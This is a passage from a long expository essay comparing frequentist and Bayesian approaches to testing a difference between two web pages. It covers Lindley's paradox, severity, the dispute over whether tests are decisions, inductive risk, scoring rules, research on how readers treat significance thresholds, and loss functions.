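Although the two schools disagree about meaning, they sometimes calculate the same number. The one-sided p-value is the area above the observed 0.50 points under a normal curve centred on a true difference of zero. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that B is worse is the area below zero under a curve of the same width centred on 0.50. Each cut-off is 1.59 standard errors from the centre of its curve, so the areas are equal, at about 0.056. The posterior probability that B is better is therefore one minus the one-sided p-value, or 0.94, the same figure the flat prior gave earlier.

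A company is therefore running the two-sided 5% test if it fixes its sample size in advance, uses a flat prior and announces a winner when the probability that B is better is above 97.5% or below 2.5%. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe this Bayesian procedure and the two-sided test as numerically identical. The two have the same false positive rate and power.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor as a test in the 1930s, accepted this reading of the p-value. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, report that he took the tail area as the probability that the estimate points in the wrong direction, as long as a true value of exactly zero is not a serious possibility. The agreement also requires the flat prior, which few people would say describes their beliefs about web pages. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic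 statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, argue that posterior probabilities calculated from such default priors are no longer degrees of belief, which would make the 94% mostly a p-value restated in more appealing terms.

### Lindley's paradox

The agreement ends when the analyst applies Jeffreys's proviso and gives δ = 0 its own prior probability. Lindley showed in 1957 that a significance test can then reject the null hypothesis even when its posterior probability is very high. Jeffreys had noticed the same conflict in 1935 while comparing two proportions, as the company is doing.

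The result follows from the Bayes factor. Let s be the standard error of the observed difference, and let V be the standard deviation of a normal prior for δ, centred on zero, under the hypothesis "some difference". If there is no difference, the observed difference comes from a normal curve with variance s². If there is some difference, the true value varies as well, so the observed one comes from a wider curve with variance s² + V². The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis is the height of the first curve at the observed difference divided by the height of the second:

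Bayes factor = √(1 + k) × exp(−½z² × k ÷ (1 + k)), where k = V² ÷ s²

The standard error gets smaller as the sample grows, so k increases with the sample size. It equals the sample size times the prior variance, divided by the variance of the data. Suppose k is 10,000 and z is 1.96, just enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The square root is about 100 and the exponential is about 0.147, so the data favour the null hypothesis by about 15 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would now be 94% sure that there was no difference.

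This could happen with the web pages if V were 3 percentage points and the company collected data for two years, with a little over a million visitors per page. The standard error would be 0.03 points, so conversion rates of 5.00% and about 5.06% would give z = 1.96. That gap is somewhat surprising if the pages are equal, but more surprising under an alternative that, as before, gives most of its probability to far larger differences.

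Wagenmakers and Ly retell an example by the statistician Jack Good that makes the same point without a prior spread over a continuous range. In their version, a bag holds ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone draws a ball 19,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets white 9,690 times, or 51%. The p-value is about 0.006, because a result this far from 50% would be rare if five balls were white. But the nearest alternative, six white balls, would produce about 60%, so the data still overwhelmingly favour five.

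The conflict has also come up in research on extrasensory perception. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) cites a test in which the p-value was 0.003, yet the data favoured the null hypothesis by 12 to 1.

### Is the test wrong, or the prior?

Frequentists answer that the prior creates the paradox. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects to putting a spike of probability, often one half, on the null hypothesis and spreading the rest over a wide range, which leaves very little for the values of δ that fit the data best. She adds that an analyst with such a prior can easily miss a real but small difference, so control over this other kind of error is lost.

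The Bayes factor depends strongly on V, the width of the prior. With the same million visitors per page and the same z of 1.96, reducing V from 3 points to 0.3 lowers the odds for the null hypothesis from 15:1 to about 1.5:1. With V at 0.06 points, the data favour a difference by about 2:1. The width of the prior matters at any sample size. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that this surprises people who are used to Bayesian estimates, where the influence of the prior normally fades as data accumulate.

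So the reply is right about the 15 to 1, but this does less to support the verdict. With a normal prior centred on zero, z = 1.96 favours a difference by at most 2.1 to 1, whatever the prior's width, so a result that just reaches significance is modest evidence at best.

According to *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022), the paradox disappears if the analyst replaces the exact null value with an interval and uses a single prior over all parameter values. But the interval alone is not enough. Cousins points out that spreading the spike of prior probability over a small range around zero has little effect on the result if the range is much narrower than the standard error. Wagenmakers and Ly go further, saying that the conflict arises whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's.

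Whether such a concentration is reasonable depends on the subject. Cousins says particle physicists often believe that their null hypotheses hold to far greater precision than they can measure. The same belief would be hard to justify for a redesigned checkout page.

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) offers a different defence of the test. The paradox holds z fixed as the sample grows, but z won't stay fixed if the null hypothesis is false. A true gain of 0.06 points that gives z of about 2 with a million visitors per page would give about 4 with four million. If the null hypothesis is true, results beyond 1.96 still occur 5% of the time, which is the rate the test is designed to have. This is correct about the long run, but the company still has to interpret a single set of data with z = 1.96.

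A better frequentist answer is to lower α when the sample is large. With a million visitors per page, a half-point gain would be about 17 standard errors from zero. The company could raise its cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 5, which would reduce the false positive rate to less than one in a million, and still be almost certain to detect the gain it cares about. Jeffreys suggested raising the cut-off in large samples, and Wagenmakers and Ly report that Egon Pearson later judged this "quite legitimate". Particle physicists already use a strict cut-off, and the teams that announced the Higgs boson in 2012 reported results at about five standard deviations. Much of the conflict comes from keeping α at 5% whether the test covers a week of visitors or two years.

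### Severity: which effects did the test rule out?

A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the size of the effect. Mayo addresses this by asking how severely the data have tested each claim someone might make. On her account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed the test.

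Her example is a test of whether a body of water is hotter than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average of 100 measurements is 152 and the standard error is 1 degree, so the test rejects "150 or less". Severity then helps judge how much hotter the water is. If the true temperature were only 151, the average would have been below 152 in 84% of such experiments, so the claim "above 151" passes with severity 0.84. If it were 153, the average would have been below 152 only 16% of the time, so the claim "above 153" has a severity of 0.16 and the data don't warrant it.

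The same reasoning applies to a test that fails to reject, such as the company's one-week test. If page B were a full point better, a week's data would have shown a lead of more than 0.50 points about 94% of the time. The observed lead was no larger than that, so the claim "B is better by less than one point" passes with severity 0.94. For "less than half a point", the severity is only 0.50. The company can rule out an improvement of a full point or more, but it would be a mistake to report that B offers no worthwhile gain.

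Severity also makes Lindley's paradox much less troubling. With a million visitors per page and an observed gain of 0.06 points, the claim "B is better" has a severity of 0.975, but "B is better by more than 0.1 points" has only about 0.08. A Bayesian who thinks the pages are identical and a frequentist who rejects that hypothesis can agree that any gain is tiny.

In these simple cases, a claim's severity equals its posterior probability under a flat prior. With the first week's data, both are 0.83 for the claim "B is better by at least 0.2 points". Mayo says severity should not be read as the probability that a claim is true, because it measures how well the test has probed the claim. Cella and Martin doubt that severity can work as an addition to standard tests. They say frequentism has no proper language for anything beyond the incompatibility of data with a hypothesis, so it is hard to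 say what support for a claim means.

The difference between the two readings matters in practice when somebody has searched for a result. Suppose the company had split its visitors by country into 20 groups and reported only the best one, where z was 1.59. If B were no better anywhere, at least one country would have a z that high in about 69% of experiments. The severity of "B is better in this country" is then about 0.31, while the flat-prior probability for that country is still 0.94.

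A Bayesian can reply that the flat prior caused the problem. Harrell recommends a model that treats the groups as related and pulls extreme results towards the rest, which would lower the 0.94 considerably. Mayo thinks this corrects the wrong thing, because the search made the test worse at exposing a false claim without changing how believable the claim was beforehand. Both would tell the company to distrust the result, but Harrell's correction requires a suitable prior, while Mayo's requires the company to report how many countries it looked at.

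## Deciding whether a verdict is needed

Severity, p-values and posterior probabilities all come in degrees, so a company that has them could do without a yes-or-no verdict. Whether it needs one depends on what the verdict is for, and the people who invented the tests disagreed about that.

### A rule for acting, or a conclusion

Neyman thought a test was a rule for acting. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), he divided the last stage of research into three steps. The scientist thinks of hypotheses, works out what each implies for the data, and chooses how to behave. Neyman called the last step "an act of will" rather than reasoning, and he wanted to replace the phrase "inductive reasoning" with "inductive behaviour".

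Neyman took one of his examples from Fisher's own textbook. Fisher had tested whether four kinds of cross between mice gave the same proportions of coat types, and got a p-value just below 0.01. He concluded that the departures from equal proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman pointed out that this doesn't follow, because about one experiment in a hundred would give a p-value that low even if the proportions were the same. On Neyman's reading, Fisher had taken a calculated risk and would now plan further experiments as if the types of mice differed in how well they survived.

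If rejecting a hypothesis is a risk, it makes sense to consider the consequences of rejecting it wrongly. Neyman wanted scientists to set the false positive rate case by case, perhaps at 0.001 where a false positive would be grave. If a rate of 0.01 left little chance of detecting an important effect and 0.05 raised that chance to 0.8, he thought 0.05 might be better. He criticised Fisher for using 0.01 automatically. He also denied that beliefs alone determine actions, since he bought accident insurance when he flew even though he was firmly convinced that the plane would not crash.

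Fisher had already attacked this view in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955). He attributed the idea that significance tests lead to "decisions" to several misapprehensions common among mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. A factory that inspects its products knows what a bad batch costs, but a scientist can't foresee how other people will use a result, and so has no costs to include in the calculation. Fisher thought that scientific conclusions should be useful to people whatever their motives. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), Neyman replied, among other things, that the idea of a cost for faulty judgements went back to Laplace and Gauss. Even if it did, that wouldn't help a geneticist put a number on the cost.

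Part of the trouble is that Neyman defined "action" so broadly. His examples include both vaccinating every child under sixteen against polio and "assuming the attitude" that a certain model describes the errors in a survey of galaxies. If adopting an attitude is an action, then every conclusion is a decision by definition, and Fisher could have agreed without changing anything he did. Health officials planning a vaccination program have to weigh the consequences of a mistake, but it is much less clear that astronomers choosing an error model do.

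The statistician John Tukey wanted to keep both decisions and conclusions and stop people confusing them. *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022) summarises a talk he gave in 1955 and published in 1960. For Tukey, making a decision means choosing to "act for the present as if" something were true. People can do this on very little evidence, and can even act on incompatible assumptions, as when someone buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also buys life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that researchers accept until unusually strong evidence contradicts it. They reach it without considering the consequences, and it joins the findings on which others build.

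The same test can serve either purpose, but with different error rates. Lakens gives the example of a researcher who drops an idea after one non-significant study with 80% power. That carries up to a 20% risk of abandoning a real effect, which is fine for someone with plenty of other ideas but a poor basis for telling the field that the effect doesn't exist. For the company, switching to page B is a decision it could reverse in an afternoon, while claiming that shorter checkout forms raise conversion rates would be a conclusion.

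Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the distinction between conclusions and decisions clear enough as a description, but not clear enough for an analyst to know what to do differently. Lakens concedes some of this. Researchers would like to build only on established conclusions, but they often have to decide that a shaky exploratory finding is worth building on.

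Allan Birnbaum, another statistician, found a similar ambiguity in the Neyman-Pearson test. In 1977 he distinguished a literal reading of "decision", in which rejecting a hypothesis means taking an action such as holding back a batch of goods, from an evidential one. On the evidential reading, a rejection reports strong evidence for one hypothesis against another, with the error rates attached so that readers can judge how strong it is. He thought scientists mostly use the tests in this second way, even though the theory describes them in terms of actions.

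A published reply, *Decisions as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's Confidence Concept*, welcomed the distinction but drew a Bayesian conclusion from it. It argued that people should be able to use inferences when they make decisions, so, other things being equal, a theory of inference is better the more easily it connects with the Bayesian theory of individual decisions. In the one-week comparison of web pages, for example, a manager would find it hard to combine "not rejected at 5%, with 35% power" with the cost of switching pages, but could use a probability of 0.86 directly in the calculation.

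### Must a scientist weigh the cost of error?

Philosophers of science turned this dispute into an argument with explicit premises. It comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, and Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, lays it out roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
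3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in an ethical sense, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner supported the second premise by arguing that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, which always leaves some gap for a scientist to cross. He supported the third with examples. He thought people would demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project's scientists would set off the first atomic bomb, and why they chose that figure, if they chose one.

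Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence in it than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, but the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will therefore serve one of them badly. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would deny the monkey a vaccine that was worth giving. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should tell both of them how probable the hypothesis is and let each decide. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which bear on a huge variety of choices.

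Lindley held much the same view, and wanted his two air passengers to share one set of accident statistics. But Jeffrey acknowledged its difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how much probability a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis, and would be hard to apply even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities.

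Rudner had anticipated this kind of answer three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted a different hypothesis, that the probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, so does accepting this one. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks this reply starts an endless regress, in which every probability needs a further probability. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, doubts that a vicious regress would follow.

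Rudner's rejoinder fails as a claim about credences. A bookmaker can offer odds on a horse without accepting any hypothesis about the correct odds, and an analyst can likewise be 86% confident in page B. The rejoinder works better against probabilities that somebody has calculated and published. To reach 0.86, the analyst assumed a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a model in which visitors don't influence each other, and a definition of a conversion. The analyst could put probabilities on some of these assumptions as well, but at some point has to treat something as settled.

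Douglas gives a good example of how values can enter at that point. Researchers expose rats to dioxins and count how many develop liver cancer. Pathologists have to classify each tissue sample, and some samples are borderline. Calling every borderline sample cancerous will make dioxins look more dangerous, which favours strict regulation, while calling them all harmless will do the opposite. Henschen answers that uncertainty about classification simply adds to the total uncertainty about the hypothesis. Scientists can state upper and lower bounds when they can't estimate it precisely.

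The company could do the same. Suppose 20 of page B's 550 orders look like duplicates. With the flat prior, the probability that B is better is 0.94 if all 20 count and about 0.83 if none do. The analyst can report both figures and doesn't have to choose the one that suits the team asking.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Rudner's third premise instead. In a 1960 paper that Audi quotes, he rejected Jeffrey's response as "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Scientists do accept hypotheses, he thought, but a person can accept one without any practical objective. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), Levi examined the view that statistics reduces accepting a claim to acting on it for some purpose. For Levi, deciding what to believe has its own aims of avoiding error and gaining information.

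His book *Gambling with Truth* (1967) turns these aims into a rule. The inquirer lists the possible answers to a question and gives each one a weight, M, for how informative it would be to rule it out, with the weights adding up to 1. The inquirer then chooses a degree of boldness, q, between 0 and 1, and rules out every answer whose probability is below q × M, because the information gained is worth the risk of error.

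The question about the web pages might have three answers: A is better by at least 0.2 points, B is better by at least 0.2 points, or the difference is smaller than that. The sceptic's posterior gives these answers probabilities of about 0.02, 0.57 and 0.41. With equal weights and q = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, so the inquirer accepts that A is not better by 0.2 points or more and stays undecided between the other two answers. The calculation does not include lost orders. A more cautious inquirer with q = 0.05 would have a cut-off of 0.017 and rule out nothing. Levi's rule therefore still involves a judgement about how bad it is to be wrong compared with not knowing, but this judgement is about knowledge, not money or lives.

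Audi mostly agrees with Levi. He thinks Rudner confuses how well the evidence confirms a hypothesis with whether the hypothesis is acceptable. A scientist can judge acceptability by a standard adopted in advance for reasons that concern only truth and evidence. For example, a chemist might accept that a drug isn't toxic, go on testing it, and still oppose its general use.

Audi also warns against the most obvious standard, which is to accept any hypothesis whose probability reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.999 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so under this rule we would accept that each one will lose, even though we know one will win. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Someone who only assigns probabilities avoids it, which is a point in Jeffrey's favour.

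Rudner's argument holds only in some cases. His first premise describes what most scientists do, not something they have to do, and an analyst who advises one company can quite easily do what Jeffrey recommends. The second premise is nearly true by definition. The third holds when acceptance commits somebody to an action, as it does for a manufacturer releasing a drug, but Levi and Audi are right that it doesn't hold for acceptance in general. Rudner's general conclusion therefore doesn't follow. But an analyst who issues a verdict knowing that other people will act on it has chosen a balance between their possible mistakes, whether or not anyone thought about it.

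Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but offers a new argument for his conclusion, applied to scientists who advise governments. Part of this argument concerns the form in which they must report their results. For example, an adviser who must describe a probability of 0.86 as either "likely" or "very likely" may know which phrase will get a minister to act. Henschen favours a more modest kind of acceptance, proposed by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which the scientist accepts a hypothesis only conditionally on the user's standards. For page B, the analyst could say that anyone who requires a probability of 0.8 should switch, and anyone who requires 0.95 should not.

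### Is a probability already a decision?

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the analyst can have a probability before anyone has a decision to make. A serious Bayesian case against this assumption starts with Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage took preferences between actions as basic and derived probabilities from them.

Suppose the manager can choose between two free tickets. One pays $100 if page B is better. The other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. If 50 of the balls are red, the manager prefers the ticket on page B, and if 95 are red, the manager prefers the ticket on the urn. If the manager is indifferent when 86 are red, the manager's credence that B is better is 0.86.

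Savage proved that this can be done for all of a person's credences at once, as long as their preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that if the manager would prefer B whether or not a competitor cuts its prices, they should also prefer B without knowing what the competitor will do. If all the conditions hold, there is exactly one probability distribution, together with a scale of utilities, for which the person always prefers the action with the highest expected utility. On this account, a posterior describes how someone would choose, so it makes little sense to treat inference as a separate step before decisions.

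Kyburg, in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, notes that the founders of both Bayesian and frequentist statistics deliberately presented their methods as theories of rational behaviour, with Savage and Neyman as the clearest examples. Fisher was the major exception. The dispute over whether statistics is for making decisions therefore doesn't divide Bayesians from frequentists.

Savage and Lindley also made an argument for frequentists. Suppose the company is indifferent between two versions of its three-week test. One has a false positive rate of 5% and misses a half-point gain 20% of the time. The other has a false positive rate of 1% and misses the gain 41% of the time. If the company only cares about its long-run mistakes, it should be equally happy to choose between them by coin toss. If it reasons this way about every pair of tests, it must be trading one kind of error for the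 other at a fixed rate. Here that rate is about five percentage points of missed gains for one point of false positives. A Bayesian with a suitable prior and loss function would trade at exactly that rate, so the company is behaving like a Bayesian even if it refuses to state a prior.

Birnbaum objected that this reasoning works only if "decision" is taken literally. Average error rates may well be all that matters to someone who ships goods, but for someone who reports evidence, a rejection from the 1% test is stronger than one from the 5% test, and an average of 3% describes neither. The objection seems right, though it helps the frequentist only as long as nobody has to act on the report.

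There is also a more general doubt about Savage's derivation. The choice between tickets measures the manager's confidence, but it doesn't follow that confidence is only a disposition to choose tickets. Jeffrey compared betting odds to a column of mercury, which indicates temperature reliably only within a certain range. Joyce argues in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* that the Dutch book argument is too pragmatic to show that rational belief requires credences to obey the rules of probability, and he appeals to accuracy instead.

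The manager who gave 0.94 to "B is better" and 0.10 to "B is not better" illustrates the idea. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. If B is better, the manager's total is 0.06² + 0.10² = 0.0136. If it isn't, the total is 0.94² + 0.90² = 1.6936. Credences of 0.92 and 0.08, which do add up to 1, would give 0.0128 or 1.6928. These are closer to the truth in both cases, so the manager has a reason to change that doesn't involve money, bets or web pages. If this approach works, credences can have standards that don't come from their use in decisions.

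José Bernardo, a Spanish statistician, defended the decision-theoretic view in a way that doesn't depend on where credences come from. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), he treated pure inference as a decision problem in which the action is reporting a probability distribution. The analyst chooses which distribution to publish, and a scoring rule measures how good that choice was once the truth is known.

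Suppose the analyst really believes there is a 0.86 probability that page B is better, and the company will eventually find out which page is better. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the analyst reported for the page that turns out to be better. It is zero if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise. The expected score gives a weight of 0.86 to the score the analyst would get if B is better and 0.14 to the score if it isn't.

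| Reported probability that B is better | Score if B is better | Score if B is not better | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.48 |
| 0.86 | −0.15 | −1.97 | −0.40 |
| 0.94 | −0.06 | −2.81 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The honest report has the highest expected score, whatever the credence. If the credence is p and the report is q, the expected score is p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many rules are proper, including one based on squared distance. But Bernardo showed that if the analyst reports a whole distribution over δ, and the score may depend only on the probability density reported at the true value, the logarithm is essentially the only smooth proper rule.

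Bernardo argues convincingly that publishing a posterior is an action people can do well or badly, and that a rule can measure how badly. But his argument doesn't support making the output a yes or a no. The analyst can report any number between 0 and 1, and the best choice is the one that states the uncertainty exactly. Declaring that B is better, if treated as a report of 1, is the worst choice in the table.

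A verdict scores best only if someone changes the scoring rule or limits the permitted answers. If the score were the probability reported for the truth, without the logarithm, an analyst with a credence of 0.86 who reported q would have an expected score of 0.86q + 0.14(1 − q), or 0.14 + 0.72q. This is highest at q = 1, so the analyst would do best to claim certainty. If the company allows only the answers "A" and "B" and rewards correct ones, analysts with credences of 0.51 and 0.99 in B will both answer "B". The logarithmic score also doesn't take orders into account, so even an honest analyst can't use it to tell whether the company should switch.

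Savage's theorem also allows a person to hold credences without making a decision. It links credences to the choices that the person would make, and the manager can have those preferences for years without anyone offering a ticket. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) write in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* that a Bayes factor supports an inference about hypotheses, but that a principled decision to claim a discovery also needs a utility function. They consider the common practice of claiming a discovery when the Bayes factor is above 10 to be only a convention.

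### What verdicts do for a research community

Jeffrey's observation about Maxwell's equations leaves open the question of why scientists accept so much if they could manage with probabilities alone. Tukey's explanation was sociological. In the early decades of the Royal Society of London, scientists could more or less meet in one room and argue about the evidence until they agreed. Modern science is too large and decentralised for that, so scientists communicate through conclusions. Tukey thought that replacing conclusions would require scientists to "rearrange and replan the entire fabric of science".

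Uygun Tunç, Tunç and Lakens developed a fuller defence in *The Epistemic and Pragmatic Function of Dichotomous Claims Based on Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (2021). They start from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by exposing theories to refutation. Only a statement that contradicts a theory can refute it, and a probability doesn't contradict anything. Suppose a designer's theory is that shorter forms always raise conversions by at least half a point, and a large experiment leaves this claim with a probability of 0.03. The designer can reply that 0.03 isn't zero. But if everyone had agreed in advance to treat the claim as false after such a result, the designer would have to give it up or explain what was wrong with the experiment.

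They also argue that definite claims are easier to criticise. If a researcher writes "this effect exists", a rival can try to refute it, and the two can design a study to settle the question. Rivals have less to refute when a researcher publishes only posteriors.

These are good reasons to have verdicts, but they aren't reasons to prefer frequentist ones. A Bayesian could also announce in advance that a claim will count as refuted if its posterior probability falls below 0.025. With a flat prior and a fixed sample size, this would be the same rule as a significance test. The argument requires only a threshold that people choose beforehand and stick to. A Bayesian might also reply that a theory can be discredited without any formal refutation if its probability keeps falling. That is probably how most theories are abandoned, although it is hard to say when it has happened, and a theory's supporters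 tend to recognize it later than others do.

Lakens acknowledges that the published literature falls short of this ideal. Many conclusions rest on studies with high error rates, and claims that an effect is absent rarely come from a test that could have shown it. Later work has also overturned more conclusions than the reported false positive rates would suggest. He adds that a field could rely less on yes-or-no claims if the people involved agreed on questions and methods and coordinated their research.

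At the company with two web pages, the analyst, the designer and the finance director can already meet and discuss the same posterior. The argument from coordination is much stronger for a discipline with thousands of laboratories than for a single organisation, and it hardly applies to one team choosing between two pages.

### How readers treat the two sides of a threshold

Tukey's conclusions are provisional, and a defence of verdicts depends on readers treating them as provisional. Psychologists have been testing whether readers do this since 1963, when Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito asked 19 academic psychologists and graduate students how much confidence they would place in results with various p-values. Confidence fell as the p-value rose, as it should, but it dropped especially sharply just above 0.05, which Rosenthal and Gaito called the cliff effect. Poitevineau and Lecoutre repeated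 the study in 2001 and warned that the average curve can be misleading, because their participants fell into distinct groups and the all-or-nothing responses of some produced much of the apparent cliff.

For *Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (2016), Blakeley McShane and David Gal surveyed researchers in medicine, epidemiology, psychology, business and economics. In one version of the survey, participants read about a study that randomly assigned terminal cancer patients to two writing exercises. Group A lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and group B for 7.5 months. Some participants saw a p-value of 0.01 and others saw 0.27. McShane and Gal asked them which group had lived longer on average, counting only the patients in the study.

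The answer is group A, whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. When the p-value was 0.01, most of the researchers said so. When it was 0.27, many said there was no difference or it was impossible to tell. They let a verdict about the wider population override a fact about the sample.

In another experiment, McShane and Gal told researchers that 52% of patients had recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, with a p-value of 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 or 0.175. They asked which drug would give a new patient from the same population the better chance of recovery. The share of researchers who chose drug A dropped steeply between 0.025 and 0.075, then changed little. With a flat prior, the probability that drug A is better falls gradually over the same four values, from about 99% to 96%, 94% and 91%. McShane and Gal reported similar behaviour among professional statisticians in *Statistical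 Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017).

A follower of Neyman could defend some of these answers, because someone who uses a test as a rule is entitled to remain in doubt about which drug is better if the test did not reject. That defense does not apply to the answers about the cancer patients, since that question involved no inference.

McShane and Gal also asked participants which drug they would choose. The drop at the threshold was smaller for these choices, especially when participants were choosing their own treatment. This fits Jeffrey's position rather well. People with something at stake noticed that drug A was the better bet even at a p-value of 0.175, but they relied on the threshold when asked for a scientific judgement.

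Verdicts also affect how researchers judge each other's work. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues showed about 500 economists descriptions of studies that were identical except for the main result. When the result was not significant, the economists put the study's chance of publication about 14 percentage points lower. They also rated it as less important and less precisely estimated, although the sample size and precision were the same. The penalty was larger when the description gave a p-value than when it gave a standard error. This counts against the idea that verdicts build a reliable body of findings, because a literature that leaves out negative findings will contain too many false positives.

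The way a result is presented can reduce the cliff. Helske and colleagues, in *Can Visualization Alleviate Dichotomous Thinking?* (2021), asked researchers with statistical training to rate their confidence in results shown in different formats. The drop in confidence around p = 0.05 was smaller with plots that showed how plausible the values inside an interval were, for example with shading that faded towards the ends, than with a plain interval or a p-value in text. These were frequentist intervals, but a plot of the posterior for δ would have the same shape under a flat prior, so the result gives some support for publishing the whole curve.

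Readers can still misuse thresholds when an analysis is Bayesian. Schad and colleagues complain that researchers in many papers check whether a 95% credible interval includes zero and treat the answer as a test, a mistake two of them admit making in their own earlier work. For the web pages, the flat-prior interval runs from −0.12 to 1.12 points, so a reader who did this would conclude "no effect", even though the same analysis gives the page a 94% chance of being better. Tendeiro and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (2024), reviewed 167 psychology articles that used Bayes factors and found misconceptions much like those about p-values.

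## Choosing an action with a loss function

If the company can say how bad each mistake would be, it can work out its own threshold for acting from the posterior it already has, instead of relying on a convention.

The first step is to list the possible actions, which here are switching to page B and staying with page A. An action's expected loss is its loss averaged over the posterior distribution of δ, with more probable values given more weight. Statisticians call the action with the smallest expected loss the Bayes action.

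### When each mistake has a fixed cost

The simplest loss function assigns a loss of K1 to a false positive (acting when there is no effect), K2 to a miss (failing to act when there is one), and zero to a correct choice.

Let p be the posterior probability of an effect. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p and not acting is a mistake with probability p, so

expected loss of acting = K1 × (1 − p)

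expected loss of not acting = K2 × p

Acting is the Bayes action when K1 × (1 − p) is smaller than K2 × p. Adding K1 × p to both sides and dividing by K1 + K2 gives

p > K1 ÷ (K1 + K2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. For a threshold of 0.95, K1 has to be 19 times K2. The company doesn't need to express either loss in money, because only their ratio matters, as *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) points out.

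For the two pages, "an effect" can mean that B is better. The sceptic gives this a probability of 0.86, or odds of about six to one, so the company should switch unless a wrong switch would be more than about six times as bad as a missed improvement. A manager who insists on a probability of 0.95 before switching is treating a wrong switch as 19 times as bad, which is hard to defend when the company could change the page back in an afternoon.

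A threshold of 0.95 can also come from a different judgement. *Familial inference* (2022), a paper on testing hypotheses about the centre of a distribution, adds a third action, calling the result indeterminate. Accepting a wrong hypothesis has a loss of 20, and an indeterminate result always has a loss of 1. Accepting "B is better" then has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), which is below 1 only if p is above 0.95. At p = 0.86 the expected loss is 2.8, so the company would stay undecided. Here the threshold comes from judging a wrong answer to be twenty times as bad as no answer, with both kinds of wrong answer equally bad.

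### Counting the orders given up

Fixed losses do not depend on the size of a mistake. Switching to a page that loses one order a year counts as much as switching to one that loses half of all orders. In *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, a technical paper for a commercial web-testing tool, Stucchio (2015) likewise objects that the probability of having chosen the worse page treats all errors as equally bad, though he agrees that it is the obvious measure of whether a choice is safe.

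Stucchio's own loss function is the conversion rate given up. Choosing B costs nothing if B is better, and costs the difference between the pages if it is worse. Choosing A works the other way round:

loss of choosing B = max(−δ, 0)

loss of choosing A = max(δ, 0)

To get the expected loss of B, the analyst averages the first of these over the posterior. For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the result is

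s × [φ(m/s) − (m/s) × Φ(−m/s)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With the flat prior, m is 0.50 points and s is 0.315, so the expected loss is 0.315 × (0.1136 − 0.0895), or about 0.0076 percentage points. The expected loss of A is larger by exactly the posterior mean, because max(δ, 0) minus max(−δ, 0) is always δ. That makes it about 0.51 points.

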